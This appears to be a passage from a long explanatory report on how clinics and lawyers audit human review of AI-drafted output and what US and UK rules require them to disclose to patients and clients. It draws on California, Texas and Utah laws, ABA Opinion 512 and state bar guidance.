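UnitedHealth Group still denied liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, and noted that the court had not certified a class. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to request certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

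### Sixty drafts in forty minutes

Few clinics will find reviews as short as 1.2 seconds in their logs, but arithmetic can expose less obvious cases. Suppose each patient's question is 150 words long and each AI draft is 200. At 240 words a minute, close to the average for adults reading silently, reading both takes about 88 seconds. A clinician who clears 60 drafts in 40 minutes spends 40 seconds on each.

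Reading all 60 pairs would therefore take about 88 minutes, more than twice the time she spent. Even if she read some pairs properly and skipped the rest, she could have finished at most 27. She therefore sent at least 33 patients a reply without fully reading both their question and the answer. To read everything in 40 minutes, she would have had to read 525 words a minute, with no time left to open a single record.

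The result depends on how long the question and draft are. If each were 60 words, reading them would take 30 seconds and leave ten seconds to check the record. When clinicians in the Dutch hospital started from a draft, their replies were about that short, but they still averaged around two and a half minutes per message. The clinician might also have read the questions earlier in the day, so an auditor should ask her before drawing conclusions.

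If she had no such explanation, the clinic couldn't properly claim a review exemption for the batch. At most 27 of the messages could qualify, and nobody would know which, so the clinic would have to put the notice on all 60 or have someone review them again.

### Checks an auditor can run

Time per item is the easiest check, because the software already records when a clinician opened a message and when she sent the reply. A very short time is strong evidence against review, unless she already knew the case, but a long time proves little because she may have been on the telephone. For that reason, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues excluded gaps of more than ten minutes before writing. Averages also mislead, since an average of 40 seconds can consist of ten careful three-minute reviews and fifty 12-second glances. The auditor should therefore compare each item's time with its word count.

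The edit rate, the share of drafts or words that the professional changed, is also easy to compute but harder to interpret. The Davis physicians left about 15 percent of notes unedited, but they had no concerns about 68 percent of the drafts they assessed, so many unedited notes may have needed no change. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent across individual physicians. The physician who changed the least may not be reading the drafts or may get better ones, while the physician who changed the most may just dislike the software's style.

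Since even a new greeting counts as an edit, it is better to sample the edits and sort them by whether they changed the advice. Hu and colleagues describe a pilot in which physicians tended to keep the drafts' pleasantries and rewrite the substance, which is what an auditor would hope to see.

The override rate is the share of the AI's recommendations that the reviewer rejects. It means little until someone knows how often the AI is wrong. A teacher who overrides 2 percent of a program's marks may be catching every error if 2 percent are wrong, but she is missing most of them if 10 percent are. Re-examining a random sample of cases can supply the error rate, as it did at the Los Angeles court, where staff were reviewing creditors' requests rather than an AI's output. The court had rejected none of the 92 sampled requests for the defects that Worledge and colleagues studied, but law students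 who re-examined the files at length found that six should have failed.

A high override rate can be just as misleading. When students working without the assistant rejected a case over the date of the last payment, they were right only 41 percent of the time. A clinic that rewards overrides may increase their number without improving their quality.

An auditor can test review most directly by planting errors in a few drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch, while stopping any faulty message before it reaches a patient. Reviewers who expect a test will look harder than usual, so the results may overstate how many errors they normally catch. Small samples can also mislead. A doctor who catches 80 percent of errors in the long run will still miss at least one of four planted errors 59 percent of the time. Four planted errors can therefore reveal a problem across a clinic, but they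 are too few to grade one doctor fairly.

The kind of errors an auditor plants also matters. In the assessments that Taylor and colleagues collected, 18 percent of drafts left out something that belonged in the note, while 11.5 percent contained fabricated information. An auditor who plants only false statements, such as a wrong dose, will not find out whether the doctor would have noticed an omission, such as a draft about dizziness that leaves out the patient's fall.

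## Telling patients

What a clinic has to tell patients about AI depends on where the clinic is and what the AI did. California requires a notice on some AI-written messages, Texas requires disclosure when AI helps with diagnosis or treatment, and hospitals in England have mostly decided for themselves. Other laws forbid clinics or insurers from letting AI take over certain decisions, whether or not the patient knows about it.

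### AI-written messages in California

California's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) has applied since January 2025 to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about "patient clinical information". The bill defines this as information "relating to the health status of a patient" and excludes administrative matters such as scheduling and billing.

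A clinic should sort its messages by their content, not by the software that sends them. An automatic appointment reminder is administrative. If the same program also tells the patient to stop her blood thinner five days before the appointment, the message probably concerns her health status.

AB 3030 doesn't cover everything AI does for patients. If the 71-year-old is at home and asks ChatGPT about her dizziness, the law doesn't apply, because OpenAI isn't a clinic. The clinic also doesn't have to tell her that a program ranked her message as routine, because the program doesn't write to her. The same is true of a risk score that only her doctor sees.

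A message that the law covers must carry a disclaimer that generative AI produced it. In letters, emails and other occasional messages, which would include a reply in a patient portal, the disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning. In an online chat or a video, it must stay on display throughout. In an audio message, it must be spoken at the start and the end.

Each message must also include clear instructions for reaching a human, who can be a health care provider, an employee of the clinic or another "appropriate person". A receptionist's number may therefore be enough, and the law sets no deadline for an answer. A clinic that wants the instructions to be useful should give the number of someone who can open and understand the patient's record.

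Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The provider doesn't have to be the patient's own doctor, or a doctor at all. A nurse or pharmacist qualifies, and the wording also covers dentists. Medical assistants don't qualify, because California doesn't license them. AB 3030 doesn't define review or require a record of it, although a clinic without a record would struggle to prove that the exemption applied.

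State regulators enforce California's AB 3030 through the ordinary licensing rules. Licensed facilities can be fined up to $25,000 per violation and may lose their permits, according to Wrigley in *California AB 3030*. Physicians answer to the Medical Board of California or its osteopathic counterpart. AB 3030 itself gives patients no right to sue.

### The drug question, with and without review

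Suppose the patient's clinic is in California, and a model drafts the reply to her question about dizziness. Her doctor checks the draft against her record, which lists last winter's fall and the second drug, and adds a sentence asking her to come in for a blood-pressure check before sending it. The clinic then doesn't have to give the patient a disclaimer or instructions for reaching a human. The patient never learns that a model wrote most of the message, but a doctor has worked out what it means for her.

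If the clinic sends the draft automatically, the message has to open with something like "Generative AI wrote this message. To speak to a nurse, call this number." The law doesn't require the clinic to add that no clinician has checked the advice.

The exemption gives clinics a reason to pay for review, because a reviewed message can go out without a disclaimer, like any other letter from the doctor. But a clinic breaks the law if it omits the disclaimer from a draft the doctor sent unread. It could guard against this by putting the disclaimer on every draft and letting the doctor remove it only after she has opened the record and confirmed that she checked the advice.

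### Diagnosis and treatment in Texas

AB 3030 covers AI-generated messages to patients but not AI recommendations to their doctors. California's Medical Practice Act doesn't fill that gap because it "does not require specific notifications to patients" about AI, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a later bill.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* lets health practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommending a diagnosis or treatment from the patient's record, but requires them to tell their patients that they use it. Practitioners must also act within the scope of their licence and review all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards. Physicians have had to comply since 1 September 2025, according to Pierce's *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*.

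In California, a provider's review removes the duty to give notice, while Texas requires the practitioner both to review the AI's records and to disclose its use. In Cohen's example, a doctor recommends prostate surgery on the advice of an AI system and doesn't tell the patient about the system. Her silence would break Texas law even if she had checked the recommendation thoroughly, but California's AB 3030 would not require her to disclose it.

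SB 1188 states the duty to disclose in one sentence and requires no particular wording, form or deadline. A line on an intake form might satisfy the duty. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which start at $5,000 for a negligent violation.

Another Texas law, HB 149, has applied since 1 January 2026 to AI used in health services and treatment. The provider must give the patient a clear and conspicuous notice when the patient first receives the service or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Lone Star AI*, the provider must give this notice even when the use of AI is obvious.

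It is unclear how far HB 149 applies to mediated use. The law borrows a notice meant for government chatbots, which tells people they are interacting with an AI. Reed Smith calls the wording "clunky" and expects the Texas authorities to require the notice when patients interact with an AI system. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* says the law could affect virtually any AI system connected with care.

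If Reed Smith is right, a Texas doctor who sends a patient an AI-drafted reply about dizziness doesn't have to give notice under HB 149, because the patient is dealing with the doctor. On the broader reading, the clinic must give notice, but it couldn't truthfully tell the patient that she is interacting with an AI. SB 1188 would require disclosure if the draft used her record to recommend something, such as staying on the drug. General information about side effects probably wouldn't require disclosure.

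A Texas clinic can avoid most of this uncertainty by telling new patients which tasks it gives to AI, and telling them again when AI has contributed to a diagnosis or treatment. The second notice matters because a patient may have signed the intake form years before she asks about dizziness.

| What the AI does | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with the patient about her health | Disclaimer on screen throughout, and a route to a human | Notice under HB 149 |
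| Writes a clinical message that no licensed provider reads | Disclaimer at the top, and a route to a human | Probably a notice under HB 149 |
| Drafts a clinical message that a licensed provider reads and reviews | No notice | Disclosure if the draft recommends a diagnosis or treatment from the record; otherwise unclear |
| Recommends a diagnosis or treatment to the doctor | No notice | Disclosure under SB 1188 |
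| Writes appointment reminders or bills | No notice | Unclear under HB 149 |

A few other states impose direct disclosure duties. Utah requires notice when AI itself gives a patient medical advice, and Colorado will require healthcare providers to give a general notice starting in January. The American Medical Association also points to laws in Illinois, Nevada and Utah on AI in mental health care.

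### Where notice is voluntary

In 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million programme to put AI tools for reading chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 hospital trusts, grouped in 12 regional networks. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) studied ten of the networks in 2024, mostly before the tools went live, and found no formal requirement to tell patients. The tools counted as medical devices, didn't change how hospitals used patients' data, and were not supposed to influence clinical decisions.

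Four of the networks intended to tell patients through posters, leaflets or local and social media. One was considering contacting patients directly, another would tell only patients who asked, and two had no plans to tell patients. Staff knew that patients might find out anyway by reading their own records.

The NHS had a better argument for not telling patients about AI than a clinic that sends AI drafts does, because a human had to assess each scan before looking at the AI's report, and the human's reading took precedence. Someone who has already reached a conclusion should be less prone to automation bias than a doctor who starts from a finished draft.

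But the tools could also determine which scans a human saw first. One network had its software label scans "critical", "high" or "standard". If the software wrongly labelled a scan "standard", the patient could wait longer for a diagnosis without any human having decided that they should. The argument for not telling patients doesn't cover this use, which resembles the program that ranked the dizziness message as routine.

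By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts were using the tools. Ramsay and colleagues interviewed staff and suppliers but not patients, so they couldn't find out what patients eventually learned.

Medical bodies tend to recommend more disclosure than the law requires. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards urged its member boards, which license US physicians, to write guidelines on telling patients about AI without creating needless paperwork. It also holds physicians responsible for how they respond to an AI's recommendations. The American Medical Association's policy calls for disclosure when AI affects medical decisions or access to care, and for patients to be able to request a review by a licensed clinician.

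The American College of Physicians wants patients to know when AI is likely to play a part in their treatment. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, gave similar advice in September 2025 for AI that directly affects care. These recommendations aren't law, though a licensing board or court might treat them as evidence of good practice.

### When the law reserves a decision for a human

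California's SB 1120, also in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI system deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional can do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, as ProPublica reported of Cigna's reviewers, could hardly meet that standard. But SB 1120 wouldn't decide the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, because that case concerns private Medicare plans, which federal law governs. SB 1120 also doesn't require an insurer to tell a patient that software flagged her claim. It does require the insurer to describe its AI in its written policies, but the patient would have to think to request them.

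### How California narrowed AB 1979

AB 1979 extends the same idea from insurers to clinics. The bill began as close to a ban on clinical AI, but the version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 mostly protects clinicians' freedom to disagree with AI. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Version of the bill | Main rule |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Clinics may not use AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment |
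| 9 April | Clinics may not use AI to replace a professional's judgment |
| 23 April | Clinics may not base a clinical decision solely on AI output, and a licensed professional must exercise independent judgment when approving it |
| 2 July | Clinics must take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals retain the ability to exercise independent judgment |

The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and the California Labor Federation and Consumer Watchdog supported it. Its author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73 to 62 percent when they used a systematically biased AI model. Bonta concluded that having a human in the loop doesn't solve every problem with AI.

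Groups representing physicians, hospitals, insurers and technology companies opposed AB 1979. The March version, described in the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), would have ruled out most clinical AI. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), a coalition of opponents said much the same of the 9 April version, calling it vague enough to become "an effective ban on the use of AI in health care". The California Medical Association objected that it would cover tools that physicians supervise, such as those that summarise records or warn that a patient is getting worse.

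The coalition exaggerated, since a tool that a physician properly supervises doesn't replace her judgment. But the coalition's concern about vagueness was reasonable, because a clinic can't know when it buys drafting software whether its doctors will reconsider the drafts.

The amendments led some opponents to drop their opposition. The Medical Board of California's analysis of the 23 April version listed the California Medical Association as an opponent, but its analysis of the July version did not. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) records that the association became neutral, as did the Medical Board. Epic, whose software drafts replies for many patient portals, still opposed the bill in July.

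The narrowing made a real difference for the woman with dizziness. The version of 23 April treated educating a patient about her own health problems as a clinical decision, so the clinic would have been in breach if a doctor had sent the AI's reply unread. The final wording requires the clinic to make sure that the doctor can exercise her judgment, which it could do even if she sends the reply without reading it.

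The July version did add one strict rule, which bars clinics from using AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. AB 3030 lets a clinic send an AI-written reply that nobody reviewed if it carries the disclaimer. But from January, such a reply may break AB 1979, even with the disclaimer, if it amounts to medical advice for a particular patient, such as telling the woman that she can safely take both drugs. Reminders, notices of changes to a record and help with finding information remain allowed.

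AB 1979 may also apply to software that decides how long patients wait. According to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, the final definition of clinical decision support covers AI that helps decide the "timing of care", but not routine appointment booking. If that includes a program that ranks patients' messages, the clinic will have to make sure a nurse can change the order, which she can't do if she never sees the messages at the bottom of the queue.

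On the day he signed AB 1979, Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding clinical decision support and limited the defence that a clinician should have overridden a faulty output. Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to settle questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). His veto message didn't discuss the limit on that defence.

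California will require clinics to preserve a nurse's freedom to reject an AI's output, but it won't give her specific protection if she does so. If her manager punished her for overriding the software, she could argue that the clinic had not taken reasonable steps to preserve her judgment, though a regulator would have to take up the case.

### Bans on AI therapy

Several states have gone further in mental health care. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for administrative work, but they must tell clients and get their written consent before using it to record or transcribe a session.

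California nearly joined them. Its legislature passed SB 903 by 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The bill would have prohibited AI from providing or advertising therapy. It would also have barred therapists from using AI to detect clients' emotions or to write treatment plans that the therapists did not review, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*.

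Newsom also vetoed SB 903 on 30 September. He considered its restrictions too broad, including a requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening results, but he invited further work on protecting professional judgment.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) gives the case for a ban, which is that people were coming to rely on "AI therapists" that no clinician oversees, sometimes with tragic results. The strongest consideration against a ban is that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, a figure from the sponsor's own announcement, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*. Someone who loses access to a therapy chatbot may therefore get no therapist in its place. Many would probably turn to a general chatbot, which doesn't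 claim to offer therapy and may have fewer safeguards.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement that allows Doctronic, a startup, to use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. A state law lets Utah's AI office temporarily relax rules for companies that want to test a product under supervision.

The state allows the system to renew about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, but not to start a patient on a new drug or prescribe controlled substances. The system asks the patient the sort of questions a doctor would ask and refers doubtful cases to a human. The state also required physicians to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could issue others in that class by itself. The American Medical Association's chief executive warned that leaving physicians out poses serious risks.

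Reviewing 250 renewals should expose a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If one renewal in 500 involved a dangerous combination of drugs, there would be a 61 percent chance that the 250 included no such case. The regulator therefore needs to keep checking a sample of renewals after the system starts working alone.

Patients who go to Doctronic for a renewal know they are using an AI service, so the trial avoids one of the problems with mediated use. But if the 71-year-old used it to renew her blood-pressure drug, she would also need to know that no doctor would read her answers. Otherwise, she might leave out the fall, assuming her doctor already knew about it.

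### What notice and bans can each achieve

A notice can prompt the woman with dizziness to call the clinic about her fall. A ban on unreviewed replies only gives a clinician the chance to find the fall in her record, and in the experiments on review, clinicians often missed such things. Notice also lets people get a quick answer from a machine if they would rather not wait for a person.

A ban protects people who don't read notices or can't do much about them. Someone in a mental health crisis is poorly placed to judge whether a chatbot is a safe substitute for a therapist. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for surgery can't take her claim to a different insurer that week, so knowing that software made the decision would help her little. A ban also addresses Hatherley's complaint that disclosure shifts the risk of unreliable AI onto patients, because it makes the clinic or insurer responsible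 for keeping a human in charge.

But bans are hard to enforce without notice, because a patient can't report that AI made a forbidden decision if she doesn't know AI was involved. When AB 1979 takes effect, the disclaimers that AB 3030 requires could alert patients and regulators to clinics that let AI give medical advice on its own. However, a clinic that ignores one law may well ignore the other, so regulators will also have to inspect message logs.

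## Telling legal clients

American lawyers have no close equivalent of AB 3030, California's disclaimer law for clinics. Whether a lawyer must tell a client about AI depends mostly on general rules of professional conduct, which states adapt from the American Bar Association (ABA)'s Model Rules. The ABA is a voluntary association, so its rules are not binding, but a lawyer who breaks her state's version can lose her licence.

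### The duties behind disclosure

Rule 1.4, on communication, is the closest legal ethics comes to informed consent. It requires a lawyer to consult her client about the means she uses to pursue his goals, explain matters well enough for him to make informed decisions, and answer his reasonable requests for information. Under Rule 1.2, the client decides whether to settle, so the tenant must choose whether to accept half his deposit, and he has little information beyond his lawyer's letter.

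LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* explains that the duty of confidentiality in Rule 1.6 covers all information about representing a client, whatever its source. A lawyer usually needs the client's informed consent to reveal any of it. When she types a client's story into a chatbot, she sends it to another company.

Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes understanding what a tool can get wrong and checking its output. That duty protects the tenant whether or not he knows about the AI, so it doesn't by itself give the lawyer a reason to tell him. Rule 1.5, which forbids unreasonable fees, bears on disclosure because a client who pays by the hour assumes a person spent those hours working.

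### ABA Formal Opinion 512

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, the first national statement on the subject. The opinion is advisory, though state bars often follow it. It rejects a general duty to disclose and makes disclosure depend on the facts of each case, but it identifies several situations in which a lawyer must disclose.

A lawyer must tell the truth if a client asks whether she used AI. She must also disclose it if the engagement agreement requires her to, or if the client is one of the large companies whose guidelines for outside lawyers require it. She must raise the subject herself if she wants to put the client's information into certain tools, if AI affects the basis or reasonableness of her fee, or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case.

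The committee's examples of a significant decision include relying on AI to evaluate how litigation might turn out. It reasoned that a client would want to know whether the lawyer is exercising her own judgment or "deferring to the output of a GAI [generative AI] tool." This reasoning is close to medicine's materiality test and relies on much the same distinction that Cohen drew between an input and a substitute. The example also fits the tenant well, because his lawyer advised him to settle because a court claim would probably fail.

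The committee set a stricter requirement for tools that learn from what users type, because they might later reveal one client's information in an answer to someone else. Before entering information about a case into such a tool, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent. She has to explain why she wants to use the tool, what information it would receive, how others might use that information against the client, and what the client would gain.

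A standard clause in the engagement letter, such as "we may use AI tools in your matter", explains none of this. A tenant who signs it cannot weigh the risk to his bank records against the time the tool would save, and the lawyer may not yet know which of his papers she will want to enter into it. The committee therefore considers boilerplate insufficient for consent. It does regard the engagement letter as a logical place to describe the firm's general use of AI, so the same clause could be acceptable as notice of that use but not as consent.

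Opinion 512 is less clear about whether lawyers need a client's consent to use tools that don't learn from their users. Its discussion of confidentiality requires consent only for tools that do, but its discussion of communication mentions consent for entering client information into a tool, without that limit. The second passage refers back to the first, so consent is probably required only for tools that learn from their users.

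### New York and Alabama in 2026

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, cover communication, disclosure and consent in Guideline 4A. They also define "material use" and "consequential use" of AI. These categories suggest that a New York lawyer's duties grow with the AI's importance to the case, much as they do under Opinion 512.

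*Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (Katz, 2026) reports that the association hopes the guidelines will "ensure that legal decisions are in human hands". However, the association is a voluntary body, and New York's courts make the binding rules.

Alabama's guidance is less strict than Opinion 512. The National Law Review notes that the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (Formal Opinion 2026-01, 2026) explains existing duties and creates no new ones. No Alabama rule requires disclosure in all circumstances, but lawyers "should consider whether to inform clients" when they use AI in a meaningful way, particularly if they use it to draft documents for a court or an opposing party, if they enter client-specific information, or if using it may affect the fee.

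That list omits the situation in Opinion 512 that best fits the tenant's case, in which AI influences a significant decision. The tenant's letter went to him, not to a court or his landlord, so an Alabama lawyer would probably consider telling him about the AI only if its use involved his information or affected his bill. The word "particularly" allows for other cases, but a busy lawyer is likely to treat the list as complete.

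The Alabama State Bar is firmer about direct questions. It says that if a client asks about AI, lawyers should answer honestly and not let the client believe that a human wrote everything. This guidance does little for the tenant, who has no particular reason to ask.

Alabama's advice on review is more demanding. A lawyer should treat an AI draft like one from a first-year associate, reviewing its substance as well as proofreading it. She should record which tool she used and when, what she asked it to do, what it produced and how she verified the result, so that the firm could later show that a review took place. The Alabama State Bar also warns against leaving AI to staff without legal training, who may not recognise a misstatement of law. If a website bot like Anna gave specific legal advice that no lawyer reviewed, the firm might be responsible for the unauthorised practice of law.

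### California's proposed comment

California came close to adopting a clear duty to disclose. In August 2025 its Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider writing its AI guidance into the professional rules. In March 2026 the ethics committee released a first draft, which added a Comment 5 to Rule 1.4. A lawyer would have had to tell her client about her use of technology, in enough detail for him to make informed decisions, if it created a serious risk for him or materially affected the "scope, cost, manner, or decision-making process" of his case (LawNext, *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output*, 2026).

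The committee changed the draft after public comments. Under the June version, described in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), keeping a client reasonably informed "includes evaluation of the lawyer’s communication obligations" about technology. The lawyer must continue this evaluation throughout the case, considering how new the technology is, its risks and benefits, the scope of the work and the client's sophistication.

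A lawyer could comply with the June version by considering whether to tell the tenant and deciding not to. The March draft would have required her to tell him if the AI materially affected the advice, and a court or disciplinary body could have judged whether she did. The June wording largely returns to the 2023 guidance, in which the State Bar had already told lawyers to evaluate their communication obligations.

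The change has a limited effect on discipline because California's comments help lawyers interpret the rules but are not themselves a basis for discipline. Rule 1.4 would still require a lawyer to explain what her client needs to know. A tenant could argue that this includes the source of a prediction about his case, but without the support the March draft would have given him.

The committee weakened two other proposals. The March version of the first required lawyers to independently review and verify any AI output they used for a client. The June version required them to exercise professional judgment about their use of AI and verify that any legal authorities they cite exist and are accurate. The committee also raised the threshold for "revealing" confidential information to an AI tool from a material risk of misuse to a substantial one.

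The State Bar does not appear to have announced a decision since comments on the June version closed on 6 August 2026. Its trustees would have to consider the amendments, and the California Supreme Court would have to adopt them, according to the State Bar of California's *Board Recommends NextGen Uniform Bar Exam*.

### California's new statute

Meanwhile, the legislature passed its own law on lawyers' use of generative AI. Governor Newsom signed SB 574 on 30 September, and it applies from 1 January 2027. *SB 574* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct errors. They must also disclose to the court their use of generative AI "for all documents submitted", and consider disclosing it in content they provide to the public.

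The statute doesn't require lawyers to tell the client. If the tenant's lawyer used AI to write the claim for the tenant's deposit, the judge would get a notice, but the tenant might find out only by reading the court file. The letter advising him to settle goes to neither a court nor the public, so the statute requires no notice.

SB 574 also provides that a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence", but it doesn't define delegation. In August, Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) presented the argument that this provision bans delegation outright rather than requiring supervision. If drafting advice is part of practising law, a lawyer who has a model draft it might break the law, however carefully she checks the result.

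The law firm Holland & Knight reads the ban more narrowly, according to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026). On its reading, lawyers may use AI to help with research, drafting and correspondence as long as they remain responsible for the legal judgment. This fits the statute better, because the paragraph after the ban sets conditions for lawyers who use AI "to assist in the practice of law". Those conditions would have little purpose if the ban already covered most such assistance.

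A proposed Florida Bar advisory opinion would similarly prohibit AI agents from taking depositions, negotiating claims or doing anything else that requires a lawyer's own judgment, according to *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 3 December 2026). An agent that negotiated with the landlord over the deposit would violate this rule even if it got the tenant a good deal.

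### What the client pays for

Billing may give a lawyer a reason to mention AI even when nothing else does. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into a drafting tool may charge for that time and for reviewing the draft. In an example from the Alabama State Bar, AI takes ten minutes to draft a brief that would once have taken four hours. The lawyer can bill for her review but not for the four hours. Under New York's guidelines, lawyers also shouldn't charge for time AI saved or time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*.

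Suppose the tenant's lawyer charges $300 an hour and would have needed three hours to write his letter without AI. With AI, she spends ten minutes getting a draft and 40 minutes checking it against the lease and the law. She may bill for those 50 minutes, which comes to $250. If she bills for three hours instead, the tenant pays $900, including $650 for time she didn't work.

A lawyer who charges by the hour is paid for time spent reviewing AI output, which gives her a financial reason to do it. A lawyer who charges a flat fee earns the same if she skips the review, so her clients have more reason to ask what she checked.

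Flat fees are also harder to judge. The ABA committee thought it might be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee once AI makes the work much faster. LLRX's critic praises the opinion on confidentiality but calls its handling of fees its "most problematic aspect". The flat-fee passage is open to objection, since a tenant who agrees to pay $600 for sound advice gets what he agreed to however long it took. But he may have agreed to that price because he expected the work to take an afternoon.

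Telling a client about the AI before he agrees to the price largely avoids this problem, because he can then negotiate or go elsewhere. The Alabama State Bar advises lawyers to settle AI billing with the client at the start. It also recommends treating subscriptions to AI tools as overhead unless the client has agreed to pay for them.

### The tenant's letter under these rules

The table assumes that the tenant has not asked about AI and that his fee doesn't depend on it. Rule 1.4 applies everywhere, so the California column shows what SB 574 adds.

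| How the lawyer used AI | ABA Opinion 512 | Alabama | California from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | Probably no disclosure | Probably no disclosure | Verify the output; no client notice |
| Full draft, with review | Consult him if the output influenced the advice | Consider telling him if she entered his information | Verify the output; no client notice |
| Full draft, without review | Consult him, but the lack of review is itself a breach | Same considerations, and the same breach | Probably forbidden as delegation |
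| Confidential facts entered into an outside tool that learns from users | Informed consent first | Informed consent if safeguards cannot remove the risk | Forbidden, apparently even with consent |

In the research case, the lawyer asks a model how courts treat deductions for worn carpets, reads the decisions it finds and forms her own view of the claim. She has used the model as a reference book. She must check that the decisions exist and support her advice, but few clients would expect to hear how she found them.

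If a model drafts the whole letter and the lawyer reviews it, whether she must discuss the AI with the tenant depends on where the prediction came from. If she had already concluded that the claim would fail and wanted help with the wording, AI didn't influence the decision. But if she first read the prediction in the draft and found it convincing, Opinion 512 requires the discussion, even though she checked the prediction. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a reviewer who starts from a finished answer may be more influenced by it than she realises.

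Opinion 512 has no review exemption like the one in AB 3030. A lawyer has to review AI output anyway, and the client may still be entitled to know that AI influenced the advice.

If she sends the draft unread, then even with a notice she has failed to give competent advice and to exercise the independent professional judgment that Rule 2.1 separately requires. In California, this is a very clear case of delegating the practice of law, even on Holland & Knight's narrow reading. Telling the tenant would still help him, because he could insist on a proper review before he answers the landlord.

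The client may also have a right to learn about the AI's role later. ABA Formal Opinion 481 (2018) concludes that lawyers must tell current clients about material errors, which are those reasonably likely to harm the client or make him consider changing lawyers. If the lawyer discovers that the unread draft applied the wrong deadline, she has to tell him about the mistake. To explain it honestly, she will probably have to mention the AI.

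Using AI to draft a letter can breach confidentiality even if the letter is good. To get a useful draft, the lawyer might paste in the lease, the tenant's bank details and his admission that he broke a door. If she uses a free chatbot that trains on her entries, the breach occurs when she submits them, and reviewing the answer can't undo it. Any consent has to come before she submits them.

The Alabama State Bar prefers business versions of the same products, whose contracts usually prohibit such training. It also suggests removing names, though a landlord could still recognise his own dispute from the address and the door.

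California's statute is stricter here. It forbids lawyers from entering confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information into an AI tool, even if the client consents, unless access is restricted to the lawyer and people she authorises who have a duty to protect it. Using a secure tool under a suitable contract should comply, but having the client sign a consent form for a free chatbot apparently would not.

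### What lawyers report and what clients remember

In Clio's 2026 survey of the United Kingdom and Ireland, 89 percent of lawyers used AI and 81 percent of firms said they disclosed it to clients at least occasionally. Only 7 percent of clients recalled being told. Solicitors in England and Wales have a general duty much like Rule 1.4. Their regulator requires them to ensure that clients can make informed decisions about how their matter will be handled.

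Clio sells practice-management software and AI tools to law firms, so it benefits if lawyers believe that nearly all their competitors use AI. That is a reason for some caution about the 89 percent figure. It is less obvious how Clio would benefit from the other two figures.

The 81 and 7 percent figures could both be accurate, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that firms exaggerate. "At least occasionally" covers both a firm that tells every client and one that has told a single client once. If firms were all the same size and 81 percent of them told one client in ten, about 8 percent of clients would have been told. A few would forget, leaving roughly the 7 percent that Clio found.

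The 7 percent figure also doesn't measure how many lawyers broke a rule, because clients may not remember a notice for several reasons. Some may never have received one, while others may have overlooked a line in the engagement letter or read it and forgotten. Some may have had lawyers who didn't use AI on their case and had nothing to disclose.

The result is still poor for the notices that firms did give, because a tenant who has forgotten the clause about AI by the time his lawyer's letter arrives won't think to ask whether she checked the AI's prediction. A firm could measure this among its own clients by finding the cases where it used AI, checking which of those files contain a notice, and asking those clients what they remember.

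## Telling students

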